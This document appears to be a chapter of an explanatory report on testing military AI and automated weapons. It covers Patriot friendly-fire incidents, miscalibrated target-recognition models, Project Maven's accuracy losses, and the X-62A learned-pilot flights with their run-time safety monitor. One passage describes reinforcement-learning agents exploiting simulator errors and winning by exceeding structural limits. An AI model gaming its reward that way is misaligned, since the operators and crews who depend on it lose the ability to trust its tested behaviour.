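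The last cause was training. The crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained, but on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed, and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

The importance of these causes differed between the two shootdowns. According to the board, a working transponder would have saved the Tornado. It probably would not have saved White if Hawley is right that the computer was tracking an object that didn't exist. A test plan could have covered the combination of conditions that killed the Tornado's crew, but only if somebody had listed a broken transponder and a battery cut off from headquarters among the conditions to vary.

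### Why the operator belongs in the test

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate the crews' behaviour. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The investigators found automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine's output that leads people to monitor the machine less carefully and then accept its recommendation without thinking.

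Operators rely too much on automation partly because they have little reason to check a machine that is nearly always right, and get little practice at correcting it, not only because they are lazy. They also lose track of the wider situation, so they take longer to understand a problem. The Army made this worse for Patriot crews by drilling them in fixed routines and putting inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, a fully automated one.

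This makes it unsafe to test the machine and the operator separately and then multiply their error rates, as in the example of the drone operator who rejected nine false alarms in ten. Multiplying assumes that operators will catch mistakes as often in war as they did in a trial. In war they may have a minute to decide, no information beyond the computer's display, and months of seeing the computer be right. If they then accept every label, they make the weapon no safer.

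Hawley argues in *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an article for the *Armed Forces Journal*, that the Army should analyse, test and cost the "manned system in its organizational context". For Patriot, such a test might give an ordinary crew a long, quiet shift with some of their communications missing, and then, without warning, send them a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. The Defense Science Board similarly recommended that training include confusing scenarios with surprises.

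It is hard to surprise a crew on a test range. Ding describes trials of Aegis, the US Navy's automated air-defence system, in which threats came only from a predictable area and other aircraft left just before each attack. Crews could work out roughly when and from where an attack would come, so the trials did not show how well they could stay alert. Congressional investigators reported these weaknesses in 1988, three weeks after the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

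A realistic test might also show that no amount of training is enough. Hawley came to doubt that people can reliably supervise a complex automated weapon, because they are poor at staying vigilant for long periods and then intervening within seconds. If he is right, designers have to change the operator's role.

Even a good test doesn't help if nobody acts on the results. Operational tests before the war had already shown that Patriot's computer misclassified objects, but the Army neither fixed the problem fully nor taught operators about it. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 warning about Patriot's automatic mode. Ding blames the order in which the Pentagon develops software, where contractors work from fixed requirements and soldiers try the system properly only near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. He concedes that the false tracks would have been hard to discover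 during development, but operators and pilots were well aware of most of the problems with identifying friendly aircraft.

### Patriot's successes and later changes

Patriot did the job the Army had sent it to Iraq to do. A Defense Science Board task force found that it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The task force counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. It judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success".

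The U.S. Army claimed nine intercepts in nine attempts. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group, called this perfect record "at best, a wild twisting of the facts" in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), because the Army's own report documented 23 Iraqi launches. However, many of those missiles may not have been heading for anything that Patriot was defending. By the success-testing formula, nine successes in nine attempts demonstrate a reliability of only about 72% at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to similar missiles, and the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had.

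After White's death, the Air Force, which controls when Patriot units may fire, barred them from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. In Hawley's view, the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

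The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement. It also increased oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's labels. The RAF's senior reviewer recommended checking after take-off that every aircraft's transponder was responding, and modifying the Tornado's transponder so that any failure would trigger a cockpit warning.

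Even after these changes, training was not much longer, and the Army kept moving soldiers to other posts before they had mastered the job. Hawley still sees uses for a highly automated mode, because a large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that insists on approving every shot. The Army therefore needs crews who can judge when to use that mode.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, found in 2013 that a new version of Patriot's software performed better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others. Old tests therefore need to be repeated after upgrades to conventional software as well as learned software. In 2017, Hawley reported that mistakes like those in Iraq still occurred in Patriot's operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script and crews met situations they had not trained for.

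## Target-recognition software that lost accuracy in the field

Patriot's engineers could look up the rule that labelled the Tornado a missile and tighten it. Learned target-recognition software has no such rule to look up, so when it fails in a new place, its developers have to work out why by comparing the new images with the ones it learned from. An experimental US Air Force model and Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images, show what such a comparison can reveal.

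### The Air Force missile detector

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition model. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the model first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from another sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the model was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but rated its own accuracy at 90%. He blamed the training data.

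The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, which is more than the subtle tweak Defense One describes. A missile on its launcher has a distinctive profile when seen at an oblique angle, but from above it is a long, thin shape that could be a pipe or a trailer. The loss of accuracy is closer to distribution shift than to brittleness as the Department of Defense guidebook uses the term, where a tiny change in the input flips the output.

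The result also can't show which of the three changes reduced accuracy. To find out, testers would have to vary them separately, which takes only eight combinations. If most of the loss came from the angle, the developers would need more overhead pictures, whereas a loss from the sensor would need a different fix.

Testing the model on more images from the first sensor could not have revealed the problem, because all of them would have shown one missile at an oblique angle. A model that recognised a missile only from the side would have scored as well as one that recognised it from any angle.

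Simpson's figures are hard to interpret, because Defense One's account doesn't define them or give the number of images. The 25% might be the share of missiles found, the share of marks that were right or the share of pictures with no mistakes. The choice of measure matters when the number of missiles per picture changes. If a model finds each missile 70% of the time, it will find every missile in only 24% of pictures that contain four (0.7⁴). The 90% might be an average confidence score, or it might mean that the model gave near-certain confidence scores to about nine answers in ten. Simpson's account is good evidence that the model did badly and was overconfident, but it doesn't show how far accuracy fell.

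### Calibration

Simpson found the overconfidence more worrying than the errors. Recognition software usually attaches a confidence figure to each object it marks, and operators can ignore marks below some threshold. That helps only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the marks with a confidence of 90%, nine in ten should be correct. In symbols, for every level of confidence c:

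P(correct | confidence = c) = c

To check this, testers sort the marks into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of marks in group b and N is the total. The table shows a fictional model, with numbers chosen to match Simpson's two percentages, that makes 1,000 marks on familiar images and 1,000 on unfamiliar ones.

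| Stated confidence | Marks on each kind of image | Right on familiar images | Right on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 | 208 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 42 |

On familiar images, the software's average confidence is 90% and 900 of its 1,000 marks are right, so the calibration error is zero. On unfamiliar images, its confidence is the same but only 250 marks are right, so the error is 65 percentage points. Accepting only marks with 95% confidence would barely help an operator, because 74% of those are wrong, compared with 75% of all the marks.

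This happens because of how networks produce these figures. In a common design, the network computes a score for each kind of object it has learned, and a formula converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Training pushes the right answer's share towards 100%. When a picture shows a kind of object that was not in the training images, the formula still divides 100% among the kinds the network has learned, and one of them may get nearly all of it. No step in the calculation measures how closely the picture resembles the training images.

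Simpson blamed the overconfidence on the Air Force for supplying the wrong training data, rather than on the algorithm. The wrong data probably explains the errors, but the choice of design also matters, because any network of this design can be overconfident about images unlike its training data.

Developers can recalibrate a model by adjusting its scores until confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled images. But most of their labelled images are familiar, and the fictional model's confidence already matches its accuracy on those. If they could get labelled images that were unfamiliar and used them to correct each group of marks, the 95% marks would drop to 26% and the 70% marks to 21%. Those figures would be accurate, but they would hardly help an operator tell good marks from bad ones.

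The software's confidence scores can also mislead when every image resembles those it was trained on. If the scores were fitted to a collection in which half the pictures show a troop carrier, they would be far too high on the river plain, where carriers were rare. Testers can calculate corrected scores if they know what share of images from the plain show a carrier.

### Project Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

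The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming more video than its analysts could watch. The software marked people, vehicles and other objects in the video. Much of the early training footage came from the Middle East, and the team concentrated on places where US drones were already flying, such as Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026, gave this account in an interview with The Wire China.

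Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a figure of about 80% for Maven's accuracy on people, vehicles and types of building, a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. But more than half of the early detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. These figures could both be true, because software that finds 80% of the vehicles can still be wrong in most of its alerts if vehicles are rare in the footage.

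Special operators in Somalia found that Project Maven's software made marks on video that flickered on and off, because it judged each frame separately, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. A score on still images would have hidden this fault. At 30 frames a second, a detector that is right on 95% of frames will lose its mark about one and a half times a second. The software also marked far too many things, and the operators soon stopped using it. Maven then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work alongside them and adjust how they used it. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Later, during a live raid, the software marked someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

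The algorithms eventually became good enough in desert conditions, but in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, gives the earlier success rate in Afghanistan as 70%. A network trained only on images of people against dusty yellow ground may come to rely on that contrast to find them. This would help it score well on more test footage from Afghanistan, so a good score there could not show whether it would work in a jungle.

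After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, Manson told The Wire China. The algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow. They also could not identify tanks that had lost their turrets, so the Americans could not use them to assess battle damage, which requires distinguishing working tanks from wrecks. A test containing only intact tanks would not reveal this problem.

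Maven's purpose had changed as well as the place where it was used. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* recounts that Pentagon leaders began Maven to meet intelligence needs and later redirected it towards artillery. They did so through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In the first, in late 2020, troops used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open on an American base, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit, according to C4ISRNET. The exercise was a sensible test of the link from satellite image to missile launcher, but a weak test of recognition, because in a war an inflatable tank is a decoy and marking it as a real one would be a mistake.

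The way the Pentagon acquired Maven may have made these gaps easier to miss. The National Academies list it among the few AI capabilities that the military added to major programmes already in service, outside the traditional acquisition process. This approach can get software to users sooner, but it can also skip the stage at which staff would normally write down the terrain, weather and targets that the tests must cover.

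### Comparing the software with human analysts

Air Force Times reported in 2026 that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software's accuracy drops below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times attributes these figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, but doesn't say when the test took place or what kinds of objects it included. The figures are for Maven models from 2024 or earlier and may not apply to current ones.

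The low figure is consistent with Manson's account of Ukraine. But snow on the ground and bad weather are different problems for a detector, since fog hides a tank while snow changes its background. The 60% is also an overall figure, so it depends on how much bad weather the test included, as the weighting formula showed for the troop carriers.

It is also unclear where the 84% came from. According to Manson, the Maven team found it hard to judge the algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Someone may have measured one later. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair, since software could search areas too vast for any human to search and leave people to check what it found.

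This objection is reasonable. If both figures are detection rates on the same objects, the analysts miss 16% and the software misses 40%. If those misses were independent, analysts and software together would find 94% of the objects (1 − 0.16 × 0.40). If the software found only things the analysts would have found anyway, the total would stay at 84%. The person in the bushes suggests that the misses do not overlap completely. A useful test would therefore compare analysts with and without the software.

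The benefit also depends on people checking the marks properly. Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Operators who accept everything, as Patriot crews tended to, catch none of the software's false alarms.

### What is known in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, every US combatant command was using Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir that combines many sources of intelligence and now includes a language model. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson mentions a figure of about 179 data feeds. Commanders may value the platform for combining these sources, so its wide use is weak evidence that its image detectors are accurate. The number of targets that the 18th Airborne Corps passed to Ukraine with Maven's help, which reached 267 on one day, is also weak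 evidence because it doesn't show how many of the targets were real.

The newest evidence about the detectors concerns ships. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train algorithms on them. In the summer of 2025, officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, that an algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says it worked only sometimes, and that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. If a drone boat has only one camera, a little ocean spray on the lens can interrupt the tracking.

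In March 2026 Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones the US military had been developing it for. Besides the problems with accuracy, engineers struggled to fit the algorithms onto many different drones, the algorithms arrived late, and some drone makers preferred their own software, although she understands that they trained it on far less data.

Supporters of these drones told Manson that the military could accept more errors at sea, because a weapon that misses there hits water, whereas in a city it might hit civilians. By this reasoning, whether a weapon is fit for its purpose depends partly on where it is used. The argument assumes that commercial ships have had time to leave the area. Testers would need to know how many might remain, and how well the algorithm distinguishes enemy vessels from commercial ships and friendly warships.

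Outsiders can't check much of this. Maven's budget is classified, and the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. Much of what is public about its performance comes from one journalist's interviews, and Kraus raises the possibility that her sources sometimes gave her a curated view. Readers can't tell from a percentage alone whether a detector is fit for a particular use. They also need the test images, the number of trials and the count of false alarms. The public record doesn't show whether the Ukrainian scores of 10% to 30% were typical of Maven's detectors or came from the worst of them.

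### Local data and synthetic images

The direct remedy is to train on images from the place where the software will work. The Americans collected more satellite pictures of Ukraine, including images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv. They pressed Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers to retrain the algorithms overnight, and the scores began to rise, though Manson doesn't say how far. A model trained mostly on pictures of a column on a road might still miss a single tank under trees.

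Local data take time to gather, and Manson points out that an army's need for software that already fits the terrain and the enemy's weapons is greatest in the opening days of a war. In peacetime, an army can photograph its own training areas in every season, but it is much harder to photograph an adversary's missiles from every angle.

Labelling is slow too. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Maven first relied on volunteers from the military services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images in frustration. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

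Detecting a large fall in accuracy takes far fewer images than repairing it. Suppose a unit arrives in a new region and tries the software on ten labelled images from separate flights. If the software is still right 90% of the time, it has only about a 1 in 600 chance of getting five or fewer right. If its accuracy has fallen to 25%, that chance is 98%. Ten images would therefore nearly always reveal a fall as large as the one Simpson described. They would usually miss a fall from 90% to 80%, which could still make the software unfit for its purpose.

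Where real pictures are scarce, developers can make synthetic ones by altering real images or rendering a computer model of the object. They could show a missile from any camera angle, or a tank in snow with its turret missing. The National Academies recommend that the Air Force invest in such tools for conditions where real data are insufficient or too hard to collect.

A synthetic picture contains only what its makers knew to include. If they render snow without vehicle tracks or give a missile the wrong shadow, the network may learn the error. Using the same rendering software to make the test images would hide the problem, because the errors would appear in both sets. Developers therefore still need some real images for testing, even if most of the training images are artificial. Synthetic data also cannot make up for a poor list of conditions, because developers will not render a tank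 without a turret unless someone has thought of that case.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and retraining by theatre

Software can also warn operators when an image is unlike the training data. One method compares the network's internal values for a new image with those it produced for the training images, and warns if they differ too much. Another runs several separately trained networks on the image and checks whether they disagree. Either method could have shown that the Air Force model was receiving unfamiliar images, which would have given operators reason to ignore its confidence figures.

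The warning doesn't identify the object, however. If every picture of a snowy field triggers it, operators have to identify objects themselves or switch the warning off. Some of the worst mistakes might not trigger it, because an inflatable tank is designed to look like a real one and a wreck without a turret may still look enough like a working tank. Testers would have to measure how often the detector misses the recognition software's mistakes, in conditions that the detector's developers did not choose.

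Armies can also keep retraining the software for each theatre. Target-recognition models need continuous updates from real-world data as adversaries change their methods of evasion, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Drones have to record usable images and send them back to supply that data. The National Academies note that some developers of self-driving cars save data selectively from moments when the software and the driver disagree. The equivalent for Maven would be to save the marks that analysts reject and the objects they add, though this would miss any tank that both the analyst and the software overlooked.

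Commercial retraining systems often assume a constant, fast data connection, which the National Academies do not expect forward units to have in a conflict. The National Academies suggest that some units will need computers and trained staff to retrain and retest models in the field. Testing is the step most likely to be rushed under pressure. If suppliers retrain a model overnight and troops use it the next morning, testers have a few hours at most, but in the example of the friendly vehicles they needed 299 passes to support a single claim about errors.

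Keeping a separate version of the software for each theatre reduces the risk that training on snow will make it less accurate in the desert. But someone then has to decide which version to use, and that can be hard. Ukraine has snow in February and green fields in June, and in March a drone can fly over both on the same flight.

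## The X-62A: taking a learned pilot from simulation to flight

Testers can check a recognition model on stored images, because its answer to one image doesn't change the next. But when software flies an aircraft, a hard turn slows the aircraft, changes its position and provokes a response from the opponent, so testers need a simulator that reacts, a real aircraft, or both. American engineers used both for the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In September 2023 a machine-learned agent (a program that chooses actions, here movements of the stick, rudder and throttle) flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

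### A narrow task with a wider aim

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the aim was to develop autonomy that pilots could trust in air combat. The programme used the dogfight, a fight between aircraft within visual range, as the "challenge problem" for developing it.

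A one-on-one dogfight is easy to specify and score. It has one opponent in a known type of aircraft and no civilians, and each side either gets a gun shot or doesn't. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) gives another reason to start with dogfights: human pilots must master the basic manoeuvres of close combat before they advance to missions such as escorting other aircraft.

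ACE also tried to measure pilots' trust. Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted sensors to the cockpits of small jets to record pilots' physical responses, as clues to whether the pilots trusted an agent to do the close fighting while they managed the wider battle. But crews can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, as Patriot's crews did with their computer, so such readings can't show that the agent deserves the trust.

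### Training and passing in simulation

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives points or penalties for the results. In August 2020 the best agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, describes its method in *Autonomy for the World*. Its agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of steadily stronger opponents. To be ready for flight, an agent had to kill its opponent in more than 90% of offensive matches and die in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. Engineers then connected the agent to real aircraft hardware on the ground, which can reveal delays and faulty connections that are absent from a purely simulated aircraft.

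Few military programmes publish pass marks this clear. But these marks measure success against the opponents in Shield AI's simulator, much as Maven's early scores measured success on desert footage.

### Why good simulated pilots can fail in flight

Training favours the tactics that score highest in the simulator, including those that exploit its errors. If the simulator overstates how tightly an F-16 can turn at some speed, agents will learn to fight at that speed because they win more often there. An agent that practises billions of fights will probably find such an error, even though a human pilot might never notice it.

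A simulator can also be accurate but leave out a rule. ACE's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, explained in Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) that the early simulations did not stop agents from exceeding the F-16's structural limits. Training therefore rewarded agents for winning even when their turns would have damaged a real wing. The team added those limits shortly before live flights began.

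Other omissions showed up only in flight. Test pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed too aggressively for a gun shot, so they suggested a rule of thumb linking closing speed to distance. Engineers added it to the training, and Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety.

The X-62A's agents also had better information than a pilot has in combat. A pilot works out where the enemy is from radar, infrared cameras and warning receivers, all of which can be wrong. Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, reports in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agents received the opponent's position and movement directly, as fewer than 100 numbers. Search adds that the aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face jamming or an uncooperative adversary. An agent that flies well with perfect information may fly badly when a radar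 gives it two possible distances for the same aircraft.

### Checking the simulator against flights

To validate a simulator, engineers can record the starting conditions and control movements of a real manoeuvre, feed them into the simulator, and compare the predicted path with the recorded one. If they adjust the simulator to reduce the difference, they need to check it again on flights they did not use for the adjustment, just as they would test a recognition model on images it was not trained on.

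The acceptable error depends on the simulator's purpose. An error of 50 feet hardly matters for a missile shot at 20 miles, but it could ruin a gun attack, so a simulator that is good enough for planning patrols may be useless for training a dogfighter.

ACE's first flights, in December 2022, produced "some differences" from the simulated results, which Hefron said were to be expected. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told Fortune (2024) that until you fly, "it's all guesswork". The team fed flight data back into the simulator.

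Test flights can validate the simulator's model of the F-16 much more easily than its model of the enemy. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* warns that adversaries are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can develop validated, high-fidelity models. It also says the Pentagon needs more aircraft that can imitate enemy fighters, with suitable radars and jammers. Without them, testers have little live data to compare with a simulated enemy's behavior.

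### Combining cheap and costly evidence

Simulated fights cost almost nothing and live ones are expensive, so testers want to use both. In a fictional example, an agent wins 9,600 of 10,000 simulated fights and 34 of 40 live ones. Adding them together gives a misleading 96%, with a margin of error of less than half a percentage point. Nearly all the fights in that total are simulated, so any error in the simulator carries over into the result.

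A better method is to repeat each live fight in the simulator from the same starting conditions and use the differences as a correction:

estimated success = simulated success rate + average of (live result − matching simulated result)

Each result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose the simulator matches the live result in 36 of the 40 pairs and wrongly predicts a win in the other four. The average difference is −0.10, so the estimate falls from 96% to 86%. Its 95% margin is about 9 percentage points, compared with 11 for the live fights alone. The improvement is small because the simulator often predicted wins in fights that the agent lost. If it had been wrong in only one pair, the margin would have been about 5 points.

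Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that the Pentagon should treat all its tests and simulations of a system as one "body of evidence". They want developers to record how realistic each test was and measure how its results relate to those of the other tests. They also point to Bayesian methods, which update an initial estimate as results arrive. These methods can give simulated results less weight than live ones, but someone still has to justify the weights. Contractors often treat early results as proprietary, so the Pentagon may not see them. Seif and colleagues suggest sharing summaries.

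The fictional calculation assumes that the same agent flew all 40 fights. ACE could not assume this, because its engineers kept changing the software.

### Widening the envelope one step at a time

ACE shared its first flight tests with an Air Force programme on longer-range combat. Together, the two programmes flew the X-62A 12 times from 1 to 16 December 2022, according to Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. The aircraft flew against simulated opponents, so a mistake could not cause a mid-air collision. The engineers could switch AI agents in minutes, and the Air Force team could fly an agent, revise it and fly it again within hours.

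The team later flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. In a defensive set-up, the human pilot is behind and can break off if the gap closes too fast, whereas in an offensive one the agent does the chasing. When the aircraft fly nose to nose, both close the gap, and neither pilot has long to correct the other's mistake.

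Failures are easier to explain when testers add one hazard at a time than when several conditions change at once, as three did for the Air Force's missile detector. If an ACE agent had flown safely when defending but dangerously when attacking, the engineers would have known to look for the cause in what changed between the two.

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports a total of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) dates the flights from December 2022 to September 2023. It isn't clear how many of them, if any, were dogfights against the crewed F-16, and Overt Defense reports that all 21 took place before the dogfights began.

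The changes average nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the 21 flights did not all test the same system. Even 21 flights of an unchanged system, all without failure, would have demonstrated a reliability of only about 87% at 95% confidence.

### Run-time assurance, step by step

The X-62A carried safety pilots who could disconnect the agent, but they are a limited safeguard at such short distances. If the closing speed was 1,200 miles per hour, the aircraft would have closed a 2,000-foot gap in 1.1 seconds. Shield AI lists limits that would end a fight if broken, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet.

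Run-time assurance automates this kind of protection. A separate, simpler mechanism monitors the learned controller and takes over when it approaches a limit. F-16s already have a version for human pilots. It predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a more gradual system, called Guardrails, which they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. It repeats these steps throughout the flight:

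1. It reads the aircraft's position, altitude, attitude, roll rate and load factor (how many g the pilot feels).
2. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn.
3. It finds the smallest margin, m, between that predicted path and any limit, such as a minimum altitude or the edge of the permitted airspace. It also checks that the aircraft could complete the turn.
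4. It converts the margin into a share of control for the backup manoeuvre, λ = e^(−βm), where β sets how sharply the system intervenes. If m is zero or negative, the share is 100%.
5. It sends the aircraft a blend of the two commands: (1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the backup command.

Suppose β is 0.01 per foot, a made-up value. With a margin of 500 feet, the backup manoeuvre gets less than 1% of the control, so the pilot would hardly notice it. At 100 feet it gets 37%, and at zero it has full control. The check uses the backup path rather than the aircraft's current altitude because an aircraft in a steep dive can be well above the minimum altitude but already unable to stay above it.

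Engineers do not need to understand the agent for this mechanism to work. They can change the agent overnight without changing the limits or the backup manoeuvre, and they can check a short set of equations by conventional methods.

In five flights, a human pilot tried to break the limits that the system enforced. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside its permitted airspace, and Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. But the load exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The system capped the command at 4 g, using a model in which the aircraft never overshoots a command, but the real aircraft sometimes did. The mathematical guarantee therefore applied to the model and only approximately to the aircraft. The engineers could diagnose this fault because the model was simple enough to inspect, and a slightly lower cap would probably fix it.

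Guardrails supervised a human in these tests, and avoiding other aircraft was left for future work. Singletary also runs a company that develops such safety software, so independent tests would be valuable. With an agent at the controls, testers would have to try the two together, because an agent trained without Guardrails could react badly when the aircraft stops obeying it near a limit. Run-time assurance also enforces only the limits that somebody has specified. It can keep an aircraft from hitting the ground, but it can't make a poor agent fight well or tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

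### What the flights established

The flights showed that learned agents could control a full-sized fighter close to another aircraft while following safety rules, and that a team could revise such software quickly and keep flying. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the agent during the dogfights.

The X-62A tests did not show the public whether the agents fight well. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Hefron declined to give the results of the first dogfights, citing classification. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, said of DARPA's work on crewed against uncrewed combat that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". The structure matters because a test that supplies the enemy's exact position favours the side with the fastest reactions.

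Gray said in Kohler's article that every lesson "applies to every task you could give to an autonomous system". This is plausible for the methods, such as adding hazards gradually and separating the safety mechanism from the agent, but it isn't true of the evidence about performance. An agent's ability to handle one visible F-16 is little evidence that it could find four distant aircraft through jamming.

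Fighters rarely dogfight now because their missiles can hit aircraft far beyond the pilot's sight, though ACE's defenders can fairly answer that they chose the dogfight as a demanding exercise, not as a forecast of war. The controlled conditions are a more serious limitation. The opponent was a colleague who followed separation rules in reserved airspace, and those rules also made the test safe enough to conduct. This was a sensible compromise for a first flight test, but before sending such an agent to war, an air force would need evidence from tests against an opponent who is free to deceive it.

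### From the X-62A to uncrewed combat aircraft, 2025 and 2026

Later tests began to address some of these gaps. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that students at the Test Pilot School had flown its missile-evasion agent on the X-62A through more than 100 test points. The company claimed that the agent's skill transferred well from simulation (The Aviationist, 2026). The students also gave feedback on software that monitors how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. The X-62A is due to receive a real radar, which would let testers see how agents perform with imperfect information.

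By July 2026 agents were also flying standard F-16s that the Air Force had modified, with pilots on board who could switch the AI off. According to DARPA (2026), the next programme will use these aircraft to test several agents in fights beyond visual range. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who was managing that programme, said "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform, and how far people could trust it, in the confusion of war.

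Kendall had said that ACE's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reports that General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and that Anduril's YFQ-44A began flight tests by the end of October. Both are semi-autonomous. *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* (Taylor) describes a test in which the YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours while an operator sent it mission-level commands. The label "semi-autonomous" doesn't specify how much of the software is machine-learned, so these flights may not all be evidence about learned agents.

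The tests have since moved closer to ordinary military use. In July 2026 an Air Force unit serviced, refuelled and relaunched YFQ-44As and loaded them with inert missiles during an exercise in Nevada, while operational testers collected data (Military Embedded Systems, *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise*, 2026). In September the Air Force was preparing to send its drones to Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise (Trevithick, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, 2026). In October an F-22 pilot in flight gave a single YFQ-44A broad instructions, including simulated combat tasks, and its software determined how to carry them out.

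These aircraft have no safety pilot on board, so a crash would not kill one, but the connection to a person on the ground may be delayed or jammed. The aircraft's own safety mechanisms therefore matter more than they did on the X-62A. Testers also need to learn how many drones an F-22 pilot can direct while flying and fighting, which a demonstration with one drone can't show.

The Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies in June 2026, four months before the F-22 demonstration, and wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that data from the October flight will guide further software integration and developmental testing. Engineers can update the software after delivery, which reduces the risk of buying the aircraft before testing is finished. But if testing shows the drones need a different sensor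 or a more powerful computer, the Air Force may have to refit aircraft it has already bought.

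## AI-guided drones in Ukraine: testing in the war itself

The makers of drones used in Ukraine often learn whether a new version works by sending it into combat. Unlike the X-62A's opponent, who was a colleague following safety rules, the enemy there jams the drones' radios, hides from them and shoots them down. Combat is more realistic than any test range, but its results are much harder to measure.

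### Keeping a drone on its target after the link fails

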